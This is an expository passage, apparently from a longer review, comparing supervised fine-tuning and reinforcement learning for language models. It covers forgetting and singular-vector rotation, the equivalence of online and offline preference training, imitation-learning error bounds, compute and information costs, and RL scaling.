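To explain the decline and recovery, Jin and colleagues examined the model's weight matrices. A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another. Singular value decomposition rewrites it as a set of channels:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

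Each channel detects one pattern in the input (the singular vector v), multiplies it by a strength (the singular value σ) and writes another pattern to the output (the singular vector u). Training can change a channel's strength, or it can rotate the vectors so that the channel responds to a different input or writes a different output.

The singular values barely changed in either stage, by at most about 0.005. Restoring the old singular vectors in a trained model affected its accuracy much more than restoring the old values, which had almost no effect. The difference was especially large in Llama. Jin and colleagues conclude that forgetting and recovery follow the rotation of the singular vectors.

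However, almost any small update would give this result. For example, if a 2 by 2 matrix has 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, changing both zeros to 0.3 moves the singular values only to 3.04 and 0.96 but rotates the singular vectors by about 8 degrees. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million entries and only 4,096 singular values, so nearly all the ways of changing it involve the vectors. If the values have hardly moved, restoring all the old vectors practically restores the old matrix, so the old behaviour should return no matter what caused the forgetting.

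Restoring some of the vectors is a better test, but it gave different results in the two models. In Llama, restoring either the strongest 768 or the weakest 1,024 recovered accuracy under the new rule. In Qwen, restoring vectors made little difference.

RL does not seem to work by reversing the rotation either. In the matrix that Jin and colleagues plotted, the angles from the original model were almost the same after SFT and after RL. RL also moved the model's activations slightly further from those at the early peak. If accuracy recovers while the rotation remains, the amount of rotation alone cannot determine accuracy. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they could not distinguish the two rotation patterns and that their results are not a complete causal theory.

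### Training with a penalty on rotation

A causal claim about rotation needs an experiment that limits it during SFT. Jin and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind in the card game, removing the part of each update that acted on the strongest singular vectors. Accuracy under the new rule started near 16% both with this change and with ordinary SFT. From checkpoint 800 to 1,200, it averaged 8.5% with the change and 5.7% without it, so the change slowed the decline but did not prevent it.

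*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a follow-up from the same group, replaces this hard limit with a penalty added to the SFT loss for each weight matrix:

λ × ‖Uₖᵀ (W − W₀) Vₖ‖²

W₀ is the original matrix, and Uₖ and Vₖ hold its k strongest output and input vectors. The penalty grows when training changes how the strongest input vectors map to the strongest output vectors. The main experiments used k = 768 and λ = 1, and the penalty added 6% to the computing time. Despite its name, the penalty resists changes to the 768 largest singular values as well as rotation, and it allows a strong input vector to gain a new output outside the 768 strongest output vectors.

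The researchers trained three models on about 25,000 mathematics problems and tested them on six other benchmarks, with four responses per question. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average on those benchmarks was 54.1 before training, 52.7 after ordinary SFT and 53.4 with the penalty. For the 3-billion-parameter version, the figures were 47.3, 41.1 and 42.8. The penalty prevented about half of the loss in the larger model and a quarter in the smaller one, and both scored slightly higher on mathematics than with ordinary SFT. Ordinary SFT raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average from 41.6 to 43.3, so there was no loss to prevent, and the average with the penalty was 43.4.

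Varying k helps show whether the strongest directions differ from the rest. When k is large enough to cover the whole matrix, the penalty applies equally to every change in the weights. The scores for the other benchmarks come from one response per question.

| Protected vectors | Qwen 7B, mathematics | Qwen 7B, other tests | Llama 8B, mathematics | Llama 8B, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.5 | 55.3 | 17.6 | 40.6 |
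| 0 (ordinary SFT) | 37.8 | 51.1 | 25.7 | 41.6 |
| 256 | 38.6 | 52.9 | 26.0 | 44.2 |
| 768 | 39.2 | 53.2 | 26.0 | 45.2 |
| 2,048 | 38.4 | 54.6 | 24.0 | 43.0 |
| All | 37.1 | 55.2 | 18.2 | 41.1 |

In Qwen, the model forgot less as the penalty covered more vectors, and covering all of them preserved almost all of its original score. Keeping the weights from changing much is enough to explain that result, even if rotation plays no special role. Protecting only 768 vectors gives a better balance between learning and forgetting, because the model learns more mathematics. But the experiments didn't test an equally strong penalty on 768 weak or random directions, which would show whether the choice of directions matters.

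In the table, protecting 768 vectors in Llama beat both ordinary SFT and full protection on the other tests. But its lead over ordinary SFT was 3.6 points with one response per question and only 0.1 with four, so differences of a point or two in the table are unreliable.

The results with extra responses also weaken the claim that RL only restores what SFT has lost. With one response per question, Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.6 after SFT and RL, just below its original 55.3. With four responses, it scored 55.2, above its original 54.1.

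## Does a reward teach something that demonstrations cannot?

The changes inside a model show how SFT and RL differ, but they don't explain why a reward should produce better changes than a demonstration. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) addresses this question for models trained on human preferences, which are pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. Many developers fit a reward model, a network that scores responses, to these pairs and then use RL to train a policy against it. This usually works better than training the policy on the pairs directly, even though the policy gets no extra information about what people prefer. Passing the pairs through a reward model can only lose information, by a result called the data processing inequality, and the text that the policy then samples contains no new human judgements.

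The puzzle is smaller when the verifier is a program. In the card game of Chu and colleagues, each reward depends on whether the equation the model has just written is correct. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per response, but it adds information that the demonstrations may not contain. Swamy and colleagues studied a case that is harder to explain, in which the reward comes entirely from data that the other method also has.

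### When RL and direct training give the same model

Both methods use the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers response y₁ to y₂ with probability

σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and r is the reward. In direct, or offline, training, the policy doubles as the reward model, with r(y) = log π(y | x). If it gives two responses probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, it predicts that people will prefer the first two times in three. Training makes the recorded preferences as likely as possible. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used offline method, does the same but measures log π(y | x) relative to a reference model.

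The indirect, or online, method first fits a separate reward model r̂ to the pairs. RL then finds the policy that maximises

average over π of r̂(y) + entropy of π

Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same policy under two main assumptions. The first is that optimisation is exact, and the second is that the two models have equal expressive power, meaning the reward model can represent log π for every policy π that the language model can represent, and no other reward.

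In the proof, both methods minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so r̂(y) equals log π(y | x) for the policy π that offline training finds. RL with an entropy bonus then moves the model as close as possible, in reverse KL, to the distribution proportional to e^r̂(y). That distribution is π, so RL finds the same policy as offline training. A second theorem extends the result to DPO and RL with a KL penalty, provided the language model can represent the best policies.

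A third theorem concerns SPIN, which treats demonstrations as the preferred responses and the model's own samples as the rejected ones. In a linear version of SPIN, the expected update is identical to that of SFT, because the additional term is the average of ∇ log π over the model's own samples, which is always zero. The samples contribute nothing to the expected update because no reward distinguishes one from another.

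### A gap that the theorems rule out

Swamy and colleagues then tested the equivalence on real models. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, using about 93,000 human preference pairs. For offline training, they ran DPO on those pairs. For online training, they fitted a reward model to the same pairs, sampled 25 summaries of each post, and ran DPO on the ones it ranked best and worst. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy, and both methods used the same DPO settings.

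With GPT-4o as the judge, online training had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher, and the lead stayed about the same with fewer human preferences. A round of online training also improved models already trained with offline DPO.

The researchers sampled only one batch of summaries before each online run and never refreshed it. Continual resampling, which mattered so much for forgetting, therefore can't explain the lead. They also tested several other explanations:

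| Proposed advantage of online training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps the policy closer to the reference model | Use the same regulariser for both methods | The lead remained |
| Extra samples make the best policy easier to find | Nearly triple the number of online training examples | Almost no further gain |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Replace the human data with pairs from the SFT model, labelled by GPT-4o | Online training still improved the offline model |
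| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar responses | Compare them with policies used as reward models | They were better on familiar responses too |

The third test supports Swamy and colleagues' eventual explanation less than they suggest. When the offline pairs came from the SFT model, online training that started from the same model only matched offline DPO. They find this unsurprising, since both runs then used similar text with different labels. But it suggests that part of online training's original lead came from training on the model's own text. They reject that explanation on theoretical grounds, because the reward model's labels contain no new information. This objection is strongest under exact optimisation, but one pass through 93,000 pairs in batches of 128 is only about 730 updates.

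### Checking a summary and writing one

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on the generation–verification gap, which means that for many tasks, checking an answer is simpler than producing it. For example, a program that recognises checkmate needs only a few lines of code, while one that plays chess needs many more. Large networks often learn simple functions from little data, even though they could represent far more complicated ones, so a reward model can learn a simple checker from little data. RL then finds a policy that scores best under that checker, while offline training has to search among all policies.

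Swamy and colleagues also prove a version of this claim. Let Π(simple) be the set of policies that are optimal for some simple reward function. RL on the best-fitting simple reward gives the same policy as maximum likelihood restricted to Π(simple), provided the language model can represent the optimal policy and that policy's implied reward is simple. Nobody knows how to impose the restriction directly, so RL is a practical way to do it. In the version of their paper published in 2026, they describe the benefit as online training needing less data than offline training.

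This can be true even if rewards and policies have equal expressive power. Every reward function has an optimal policy, but computing that policy from the reward requires solving an RL problem. To choose the next token well, a policy must in effect account for how good all the possible continuations are, whereas a reward model only scores the finished response.

Some evidence suggests that checking summaries is fairly simple. Reward models much smaller than the policy were nearly as good as policy-sized ones at choosing the best of several summaries. The researchers also predicted that online training would lose its advantage if checking became as hard as writing, and tested this on two such tasks.

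In the first experiment, the model wrote two-word summaries, so there was little to plan. A round of online training raised the offline model's win rate by about one point at most. In the second experiment, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a human-written reference. Checking a summary would require the reference, and a model with access to the reference could copy it. Online training gave no improvement, although a second pass of offline DPO helped slightly, so the model still had room to improve.

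Both predictions came true, but the experiments also changed other things. Two-word summaries leave less room for any method to improve. In the ROUGE-L experiment, the offline pairs were the best and worst of 25 summaries from the SFT model, so offline training had the kind of data that only online training had in the main experiment. That alone could have removed online training's lead.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute the idea that policies make worse reward models because they must learn to generate as well as check. If that were the reason, a policy should do especially badly where generating is much harder than checking. They trained Pythia-1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. Used as a reward model, the policy ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly,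 against 98.0% for a separate reward model, even though it generated no correct cycles.

A policy can therefore learn to check without learning to generate. According to Razin and colleagues, policies are usually weak reward models because they rely on the exact tokens in a response. Their result still supports the broader idea that checking is easier to learn than generating, since direct training produced an excellent checker that was useless as a generator. RL might not have produced a better generator, because it would have had no correct cycles to reinforce.

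### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

An older argument for interaction comes from robotics and games, where the counterpart of SFT is behaviour cloning. The learner copies what an expert did in each situation the expert encountered. Suppose that it has a probability ε of a wrong action at each step. A mistake can take it into situations that the demonstrations never covered, where it may keep failing until the end. An error at the first of H steps can then cost H steps, an error at the second H − 1, and so on, for an expected loss of about

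ε × (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εH² / 2

With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the learner loses about 5 of the 100 steps. Doubling H roughly quadruples the loss. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that this quadratic growth can occur even in an environment with three states.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed DAgger. The learner acts, and the expert then gives the action it would have taken in each situation the learner reached. If a single wrong action never adds more than μ to the total loss, the total loss is at most about μεH, which grows linearly with H. DAgger uses no reward. It helps because the learner trains on situations it reached itself, much as a student model does when it is distilled on its own text.

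Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that plain imitation can also avoid quadratic growth when it uses the log loss, which is the NLL loss of SFT. For an expert that always does the same thing in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

expert's average reward − learner's average reward ≤ 8R × log(2|Π| / δ) / n

where R is the highest possible total reward, n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The length H does not appear. If the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, R is 1 and long responses cost nothing extra. If every step can earn 1, R equals H and the loss grows linearly.

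The proof uses whole sequences. The expert and the learner produce the same sequence until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree somewhere is the same whichever of them is acting. If they rarely disagree on the demonstrations, they therefore rarely disagree when the learner acts, and a disagreement lowers the total reward by at most R. A longer demonstration also gives the learner more steps to learn from.

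The result has three important conditions:

- The learner must be able to represent the expert exactly.
- It must use the same weights at every step, or log |Π| will grow with H.
- The expert must not vary its behaviour. If it does, the worst-case loss falls only as 1/√n, and with a reward at every step the number of demonstrations needed grows as H² again.

Foster and colleagues also prove that even interactive imitation cannot guarantee better rates than these without further assumptions. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, lengthening episodes from 50 to 500 steps did not make imitation noticeably worse. But small transformers trained to close brackets in the correct order did worse on longer sequences, which the researchers think is because those sequences require a more complex expert.

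Language models use the same weights for every token, but the other two conditions are doubtful. Demonstrators vary their wording and methods, and a small model may be unable to represent a larger one. Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study a learner that cannot represent its demonstrator. In that case, any next-token prediction objective can do worse than the best policy the learner could represent, by a factor that grows in proportion to the sequence length H. Other methods could in principle keep this factor constant.

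It is also unclear whether interaction helps in the same way for text. Swamy and colleagues point out that a language model cannot delete what it has written, so it has no obvious way to recover from a mistake. This argument is convincing for short answers, but a model that reasons at length can correct itself as it writes, and the repeated attempts in the card game let the RL-trained model practise recovering from errors.

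### Demonstrations that differ in quality

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares what a model can learn from n correct demonstrations with what it can learn from scores for n of its own responses. Each token gets a reward of 0 until the response reaches a correct solution and 1 from then on, up to a budget of H tokens. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, a response that reaches the solution after 300 scores about 700, so the score depends on speed as well as correctness.

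Their theorem has two conditions on the original model. Its responses must be heterogeneous, meaning that correct ones differ widely in how quickly they reach the solution. It must also have at least some fixed probability c of sampling a response well above its own average, which they call anti-concentration. The shortfall from the best policy is then

any method without a verifier, in the worst case: at least of order H / √n

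a simple method with a verifier: at most of order H × log(|R| / δ) / (c × n)

where |R| is the number of reward functions that the verifier has to choose between. If n grows in proportion to H, the first shortfall grows as √H while the second stays roughly constant. With H and n both at 1,024, the main factors are 32 and 1.

An imitator has to reproduce the demonstrator's mixture of quick and slow solutions because nothing in the data marks the quick ones as better, whereas a reward does. This agrees with the results of Foster and colleagues, in which the slower rate also comes from variation in the demonstrator's behaviour.

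Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that maximum likelihood has a shortfall of order 1/n even when the demonstrations vary, provided that every demonstration earns the maximum reward and the learner can represent the demonstrator. The theorem about verifiers therefore matters most when the demonstrations are all correct but differ in quality, not just in wording.

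It also requires the demonstrator to be fairly close to the original model, so it doesn't cover SFT on a much stronger model's responses, which produced many of SFT's best results in earlier experiments.

Setlur and colleagues first tested the theory on a synthetic task with GPT-2 XL, where a correct response had to contain a hidden five-token sequence. As the token budget grew, SFT fell further behind the demonstrator, while RL almost matched the demonstrator until the budget was much larger. When they made the original model's responses less varied, SFT beat RL.

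The mathematics experiments used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. For SFT, each training example joined several wrong attempts to a correct one. The verifier-based method sampled several answers and used a trained verifier to choose the best. It was about eight times as efficient as SFT with test-time tokens and six times as efficient with training data. SFT again did better on problems with little variation between solutions. These results support verification more than RL, because the experiments did not include RL and the model had a verifier to choose among its finished answers at test time, which an RL-trained policy would not have.

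### Working out the reward from demonstrations

These results leave open whether the demonstrations lack information or SFT fails to use it. Joshi and colleagues show that SFT can fail to use information that is available. They assume that a known list of possible reward functions includes the true one. Suppose every prompt has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and the list contains two reward functions, one that accepts only 0 and one that accepts both answers. If all the demonstrations show 0, both reward functions fit. A policy that answers 1 on every new prompt can then have the same training likelihood as one that answers 0, even though 0 is correct under both reward functions.

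Their alternative gives each reward function on the list a weight of 1. For each prompt, it adds up the weights of the functions that accept each answer and chooses the answer with the largest total. After receiving the demonstration, it removes the functions that reject the demonstrated answer and doubles the weights of those that accept that answer but reject the chosen one. It receives no feedback on whether its own answer was correct.

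Even so, the method makes at most log₂|R| mistakes for a list of |R| functions. The chosen answer had the most support, so doubling never adds more weight than is removed, and the total never exceeds |R|. The true reward function's weight doubles with every mistake, so after M mistakes 2^M can be at most |R|. With a million candidates, the method makes at most 19 mistakes.

A model can therefore learn a reward from demonstrations, at least when the list is short enough to search. For a large neural network the list would be far too long, so this is not a practical replacement for SFT. SFT does optimise reward indirectly, because its objective on correct demonstrations is a lower bound on expected reward. Some of the reweighting methods discussed later start from this bound.

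### Does any of this predict success under a changed rule?

The bounds for SFT and for verifier-based training all assume that test problems come from the same distribution as the training problems. Setlur and colleagues write that SFT memorises heterogeneous problems, but they too tested on new problems of the same kind. DAgger addresses a change in distribution, but the learner causes that change through its own mistakes, and the rules of the task stay the same. Hou and colleagues' theorem about a very small transformer is an exception, because its test prompts contain different cues from those in its training prompts.

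The equivalence theorem also implies that if the training data determine a single best policy, online and offline training both find it, so the resulting models must behave identically under a new rule. With limited data, many policies may fit equally well but respond differently to unfamiliar prompts. In that case, the theorem shows only that both methods select from the same set of policies, so either method could generalise better.

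Tests of reward models give mixed support to the idea that a learned checker transfers well. Razin and colleagues trained six language models as reward models on general preference data. Separate reward models were usually more accurate than policies when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses, but policies did as well or better on the new subjects of mathematics and code.

In the card game, the reward could not have taught the new rule either, because every training prompt stated the old one. A checker that always counts a king as 10 would score every training response correctly, and it is arguably simpler than one that reads the value from the prompt. Varied prompts would distinguish the two checkers, and they also helped SFT in Lin and colleagues' experiments.

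## How much more does RL cost?

In RL, the model must generate outputs before they can be scored, and generating them takes a lot of computation. Much of the appeal of a better SFT loss is that it might avoid this computation.

### Counting operations

A model with N parameters needs about 2N arithmetic operations to generate a token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token takes about 6N, including 4N to work out how each parameter should change. SFT on one 8,000-token demonstration therefore takes 8,000 × 6N = 48,000N operations. RL with 16 rollouts of the same length generates and trains on 128,000 tokens, which takes 128,000 × (2N + 6N) = 1,024,000N operations, or about 21 times as many.

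| Training on one problem | Operations | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, 1 demonstration | 48,000N | 1 |
| SFT, 16 demonstrations | 768,000N | 16 |
| RL, 16 rollouts | 1,024,000N | 21 |
| RL with a reference model | 1,280,000N | 27 |
| RL with a reference model and a critic | 2,048,000N | 43 |

RL takes more compute than SFT mostly because it uses more responses. Per token, it takes only a third more, so the gap nearly closes when SFT gets as many responses as RL, as in Hou and colleagues' experiments. The reference model in the table processes each rollout to compute a KL penalty. The critic is PPO's second network, here as large as the policy. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs and found that at small compute budgets, a critic can save enough rollouts to make up for the compute it uses. At large budgets,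 GRPO can match PPO with less compute.

Counting operations understates how much longer RL takes than supervised fine-tuning. A model processes all the tokens of a demonstration at once, but it must generate a rollout one token at a time and load its weights from memory at each step. Some rollouts also take much longer than others, which can leave processors idle. RL runs can also fail. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that some of their configurations became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor).

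On the other hand, the table leaves out the computation needed to write the demonstration. If a teacher with 32 billion parameters writes it for a student with 14 billion, each token takes 64 billion operations to write and 84 billion to train on. RL then takes 12 times as much computation as SFT, instead of 21. If a verifier rejects three of every four of the teacher's solutions, the ratio falls to about 5. Demonstrations written by people don't need this computation, but the writers have to be paid.

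The ratio can be higher. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on mathematics with both methods. RL used 1.6 million rollouts, while SFT used one and a half passes through 40,000 demonstrations. If the responses were equally long, RL took about 36 times as many operations as SFT.

The extra computation did not reliably improve transfer. RL raised both models' mathematics scores, but on many other tasks it raised one model's score and lowered the other's. SFT made Gemma worse on every kind of task outside mathematics, yet the SFT version of Qwen beat the RL versions on a set of graduate-level science questions. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations suited Qwen better because another Qwen model had written them.

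### Counting bits

RL also gives the model much less information for its computation. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a pass-or-fail reward carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits

A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit on average, when the model succeeds half the time. If the problem has exactly one correct answer, a demonstration of it carries −log₂ p bits, where p is the model's probability of producing that answer.

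| Pass rate | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits from a demonstration | 10.0 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Bits from one reward | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 1.0 | 0.47 |

When the pass rate is above 50%, a reward gives the model more information than a demonstration does. But a model that starts at 0.1% spends most of its training at pass rates where rewards provide almost no information. Pretraining and SFT therefore make RL more efficient by raising the pass rate before RL starts.

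Information per operation is bits per response multiplied by responses per operation, and long rollouts reduce the second factor. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that RL provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per unit of compute than pretraining. Ord puts pretraining at about 3 bits per token for most of its course. A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before it receives one bit, and an agent on a long task may write a million. These figures imply ratios of about 30,000 and 3 million, the second of which exceeds his range, so the range is only a rough guide.

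Ord compares RL with pretraining, but the same calculation works for SFT. John Schulman's *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) puts the loss on typical language-model datasets at about 1 bit per token, so memorising them takes at most that much information. At that rate, one demonstration in the cost example provides about 8,000 bits, while 16 rollouts provide at most 16. SFT therefore provides roughly 10,000 times as much information per operation as RL.

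Schulman also shows why the rollouts don't add to the total. In the policy gradient, ∇ log π(y | x) depends only on the model and the response it sampled, so all the information in the update about which answers are right comes from the advantage, a single number. At one bit per response, training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 samples each provides at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with RL and no SFT, received at most 5.3 million bits. According to Khatri and colleagues, its RL run took 100,000 GPU-hours, so it received at most 53 bits per GPU-hour. The limit applies to policy-gradient methods with one reward per response. An algorithm that also learned to predict what its environment does next could extract more information.

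From his count, Schulman predicted that RL would need few trainable parameters, and he tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on to each weight matrix. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest version has 3 million parameters, which is ample room for 320,000 bits. RL with this version learned mathematics as well as RL on all the weights. But in SFT on large datasets, small add-ons ran out of capacity and learned more slowly.

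### Why so few bits can be enough

RL works better than its few bits of information would suggest. A common explanation is that those bits all concern success at the task, whereas most of the bits in a demonstration concern its wording. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of this argument. Features of a response that help the model succeed correlate with higher rewards, while the effects of other features, which vary at random, cancel out over many fresh samples. SFT has no reward to separate the two kinds of features, so it must fit both.

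They tested the idea with TinyLoRA, a method that shrinks the update until it can hold almost no information. It trains a few numbers, which fixed random matrices convert into changes across the model's weights. With 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, RL with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. SFT with the same 13 numbers reached 83%. With 120 numbers, RL scored 95% and SFT 84%. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform as well as RL.

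The size of the gain from training 13 numbers is uncertain, because another table in the paper lists the untrained model at 88.2% on the same test. The model may also have seen similar problems in pretraining. But training 13 numbers on harder problems also raised its average on six mathematics tests from 40.3 to 50.1, compared with 55.2 when RL could change every weight. The comparison with SFT is weaker evidence, since only RL used the model's own outputs. SFT on text to which the model already assigns high probability might need fewer trainable numbers.

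Supporters of the reply often point out that imitating the model's own successes works less well than RL, even though the data are similar. In the controlled experiments in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), imitation improved faster at first but levelled off while RL kept improving.

The base model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups with 1,024 attempts at each, while the RL model reliably solved them within 16 attempts. RL therefore did more than teach the model to repeat complete solutions that the base model could already find.

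However, the objective can't fully explain the difference, since RL with rewards of 1 and 0 is close to Chen and colleagues' Iterative-SFT, which also worked well. The argument about targeted bits depends partly on fresh data, because the random details of a response cancel out only when the samples come from the current model.

### How performance grows with compute

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring what additional RL compute buys. They trained mostly an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on 1,000 held-out problems from the same dataset. The pass rate R after compute C followed an S-shaped curve:

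R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run closely predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000.

For their best recipe, B was about 2, so reaching 90% of the possible gain takes about 3 times as much compute as reaching half of it, and reaching 99% takes about 10 times as much. Training further on the same problems with the same recipe can add only the remaining 1%.

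Developers can raise the ceiling, though. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches and longer responses also helped. A larger model with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of its network for each token, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute.

These curves show performance on new problems of the same kind as the training problems, and performance on other tasks can follow a different pattern. In runs with small batches, scores on other benchmarks stopped improving early while the score on problems held out from the training set kept rising. Cheng and colleagues also found that how well such curves predict later performance depends on the training data and the test.

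Two theoretical and small-scale analyses differ on how much of a larger budget should go to RL. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share for RL rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), which also includes SFT, that share first rises and then falls as the total budget grows. Better pretraining shifts the best split towards RL, but if pretraining is fixed, a larger budget for the later stages shifts it towards SFT. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL used only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining.

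### Has RL become too expensive to scale?

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord argues that large increases in RL compute will soon be impractical. His evidence comes mainly from charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models o1 and o3. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 100 times more test-time compute raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that matching the gain from 100 times more test-time compute takes 10,000 times more RL compute. A straight line through the o1 figures gives about 4,300 times, but the o3 chart is consistent with his figure, since the score rises from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

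Scaling up RL was still cheap at first because RL made up so little of the total training cost. That changes once RL costs as much as pretraining, as it apparently did for xAI's Grok 4 by July 2025. From there, ten times more RL makes training 5.5 times as expensive overall. Ord expected developers to manage another 10-fold or 100-fold increase in RL before cheap scaling ended, and expected most later gains to come from longer reasoning, which users pay for each time they use the model.

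Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that extra test-time compute is often better value, but argues that the 10,000-fold figure is based on a few points read from charts. Better algorithms can also change how quickly performance improves with compute. Khatri and colleagues' best recipe improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO on comparable tests, although at far smaller scales than o1 or o3. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year.

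Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that further RL still brought steady gains on both training problems and unseen tasks. Meta also penalised long reasoning, and on some tests the model learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens before its solutions grew longer again. RL can therefore shorten reasoning as well as lengthen it. However, Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that some models now keep improving when given more compute per task than they ever used in training, which fits Ord's expectation that test-time compute would matter more.

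Model capabilities kept rising quickly through 2026, so any limit on RL has not stopped progress. But Ord's forecast was about price, which is harder to check. Meta's gains grew with the logarithm of the number of RL steps, so each equal gain still required multiplying the number of steps by the same factor, as Ord assumed. Meta's chart is in steps rather than operations or money, so it can't show how close RL is to becoming unaffordable.

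### Could a shortage of bits prevent memorisation?

RL may receive too little information to memorise much, which is plausible for long demonstrations. At 1 bit per token, 40,000 demonstrations of 8,000 tokens contain about 320 million bits, while the 1.6 million rollouts in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues provide at most 1.6 million bits. Rewards can't transmit the wording of text that the model never sees. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* supports this with a small experiment of 60 training runs. Supervised learning could memorise one of N possible values in a fixed number of attempts, whereas with right-or-wrong rewards the number of attempts grew in proportion to N.

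When the answers are short, however, the rewards could provide enough information for a model to memorise every final answer. Schulman's mathematics run provided up to 32 bits per problem, and a whole number below 1,000 takes only about 10 bits to specify.

The best formal support comes from Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They prove that a model whose update compresses to C bits can't do much worse on new problems than on its m training problems. For rewards between 0 and 1 and n responses per problem, with probability at least 1 − δ,

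average reward on new problems ≥ average training reward − (1 + 1/√n) × √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

With 500,000 problems, 64 responses to each and δ = 0.05, a one-kilobyte update can lose at most about 8 percentage points. There are too few possible one-kilobyte updates for many of them to fit the training problems by luck.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, and obtained guarantees above the base model's accuracy in all four. *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Bridgewater AIA Labs, 2026) reports that even the smallest ordinary LoRA update was too large to give a useful guarantee, so they first trained a teacher with RL and then trained a student to learn from it using a smaller TinyLoRA update.

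The theorem limits the size of the final update whatever method produced it, including SFT. The limit of one bit per reward doesn't rule out memorising in ordinary RL. Sixteen rewards per problem can carry 16 bits, while keeping the loss below 10 points in this example requires an update of about 0.02 bits per problem. Ordinary RL also changes all the weights, and nothing forces the resulting update to compress that far.

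Like the bounds in the previous section, the guarantee covers only new problems from the same source as the training problems. A shortage of bits might stop RL from memorising thousands of solutions, but RL could still learn a narrow rule, such as always counting a king as 10, because such a rule takes very few bits to store.

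## Is supervised fine-tuning RL with the wrong weights?

RL takes a lot of compute, mainly because the model has to generate and learn from many rollouts. If RL generalises better only because it weights its training text differently, developers could change the weights in the SFT loss and skip the rollouts. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that SFT is already a form of RL with one badly chosen weight. Its correction, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model currently gives that token. DFT changes one line of code and raised scores in mathematics, though not on every kind of task. The algebra behind it is correct but supports a narrower conclusion than the paper draws.

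### Rewriting the SFT gradient

For a prompt x with demonstration y*, SFT moves the weights in the direction

∇ log π(y* | x)

We can write this as a sum over every possible response, using an indicator 1[y = y*] that equals 1 for the demonstration and 0 for everything else:

Σ 1[y = y*] × ∇ log π(y | x)

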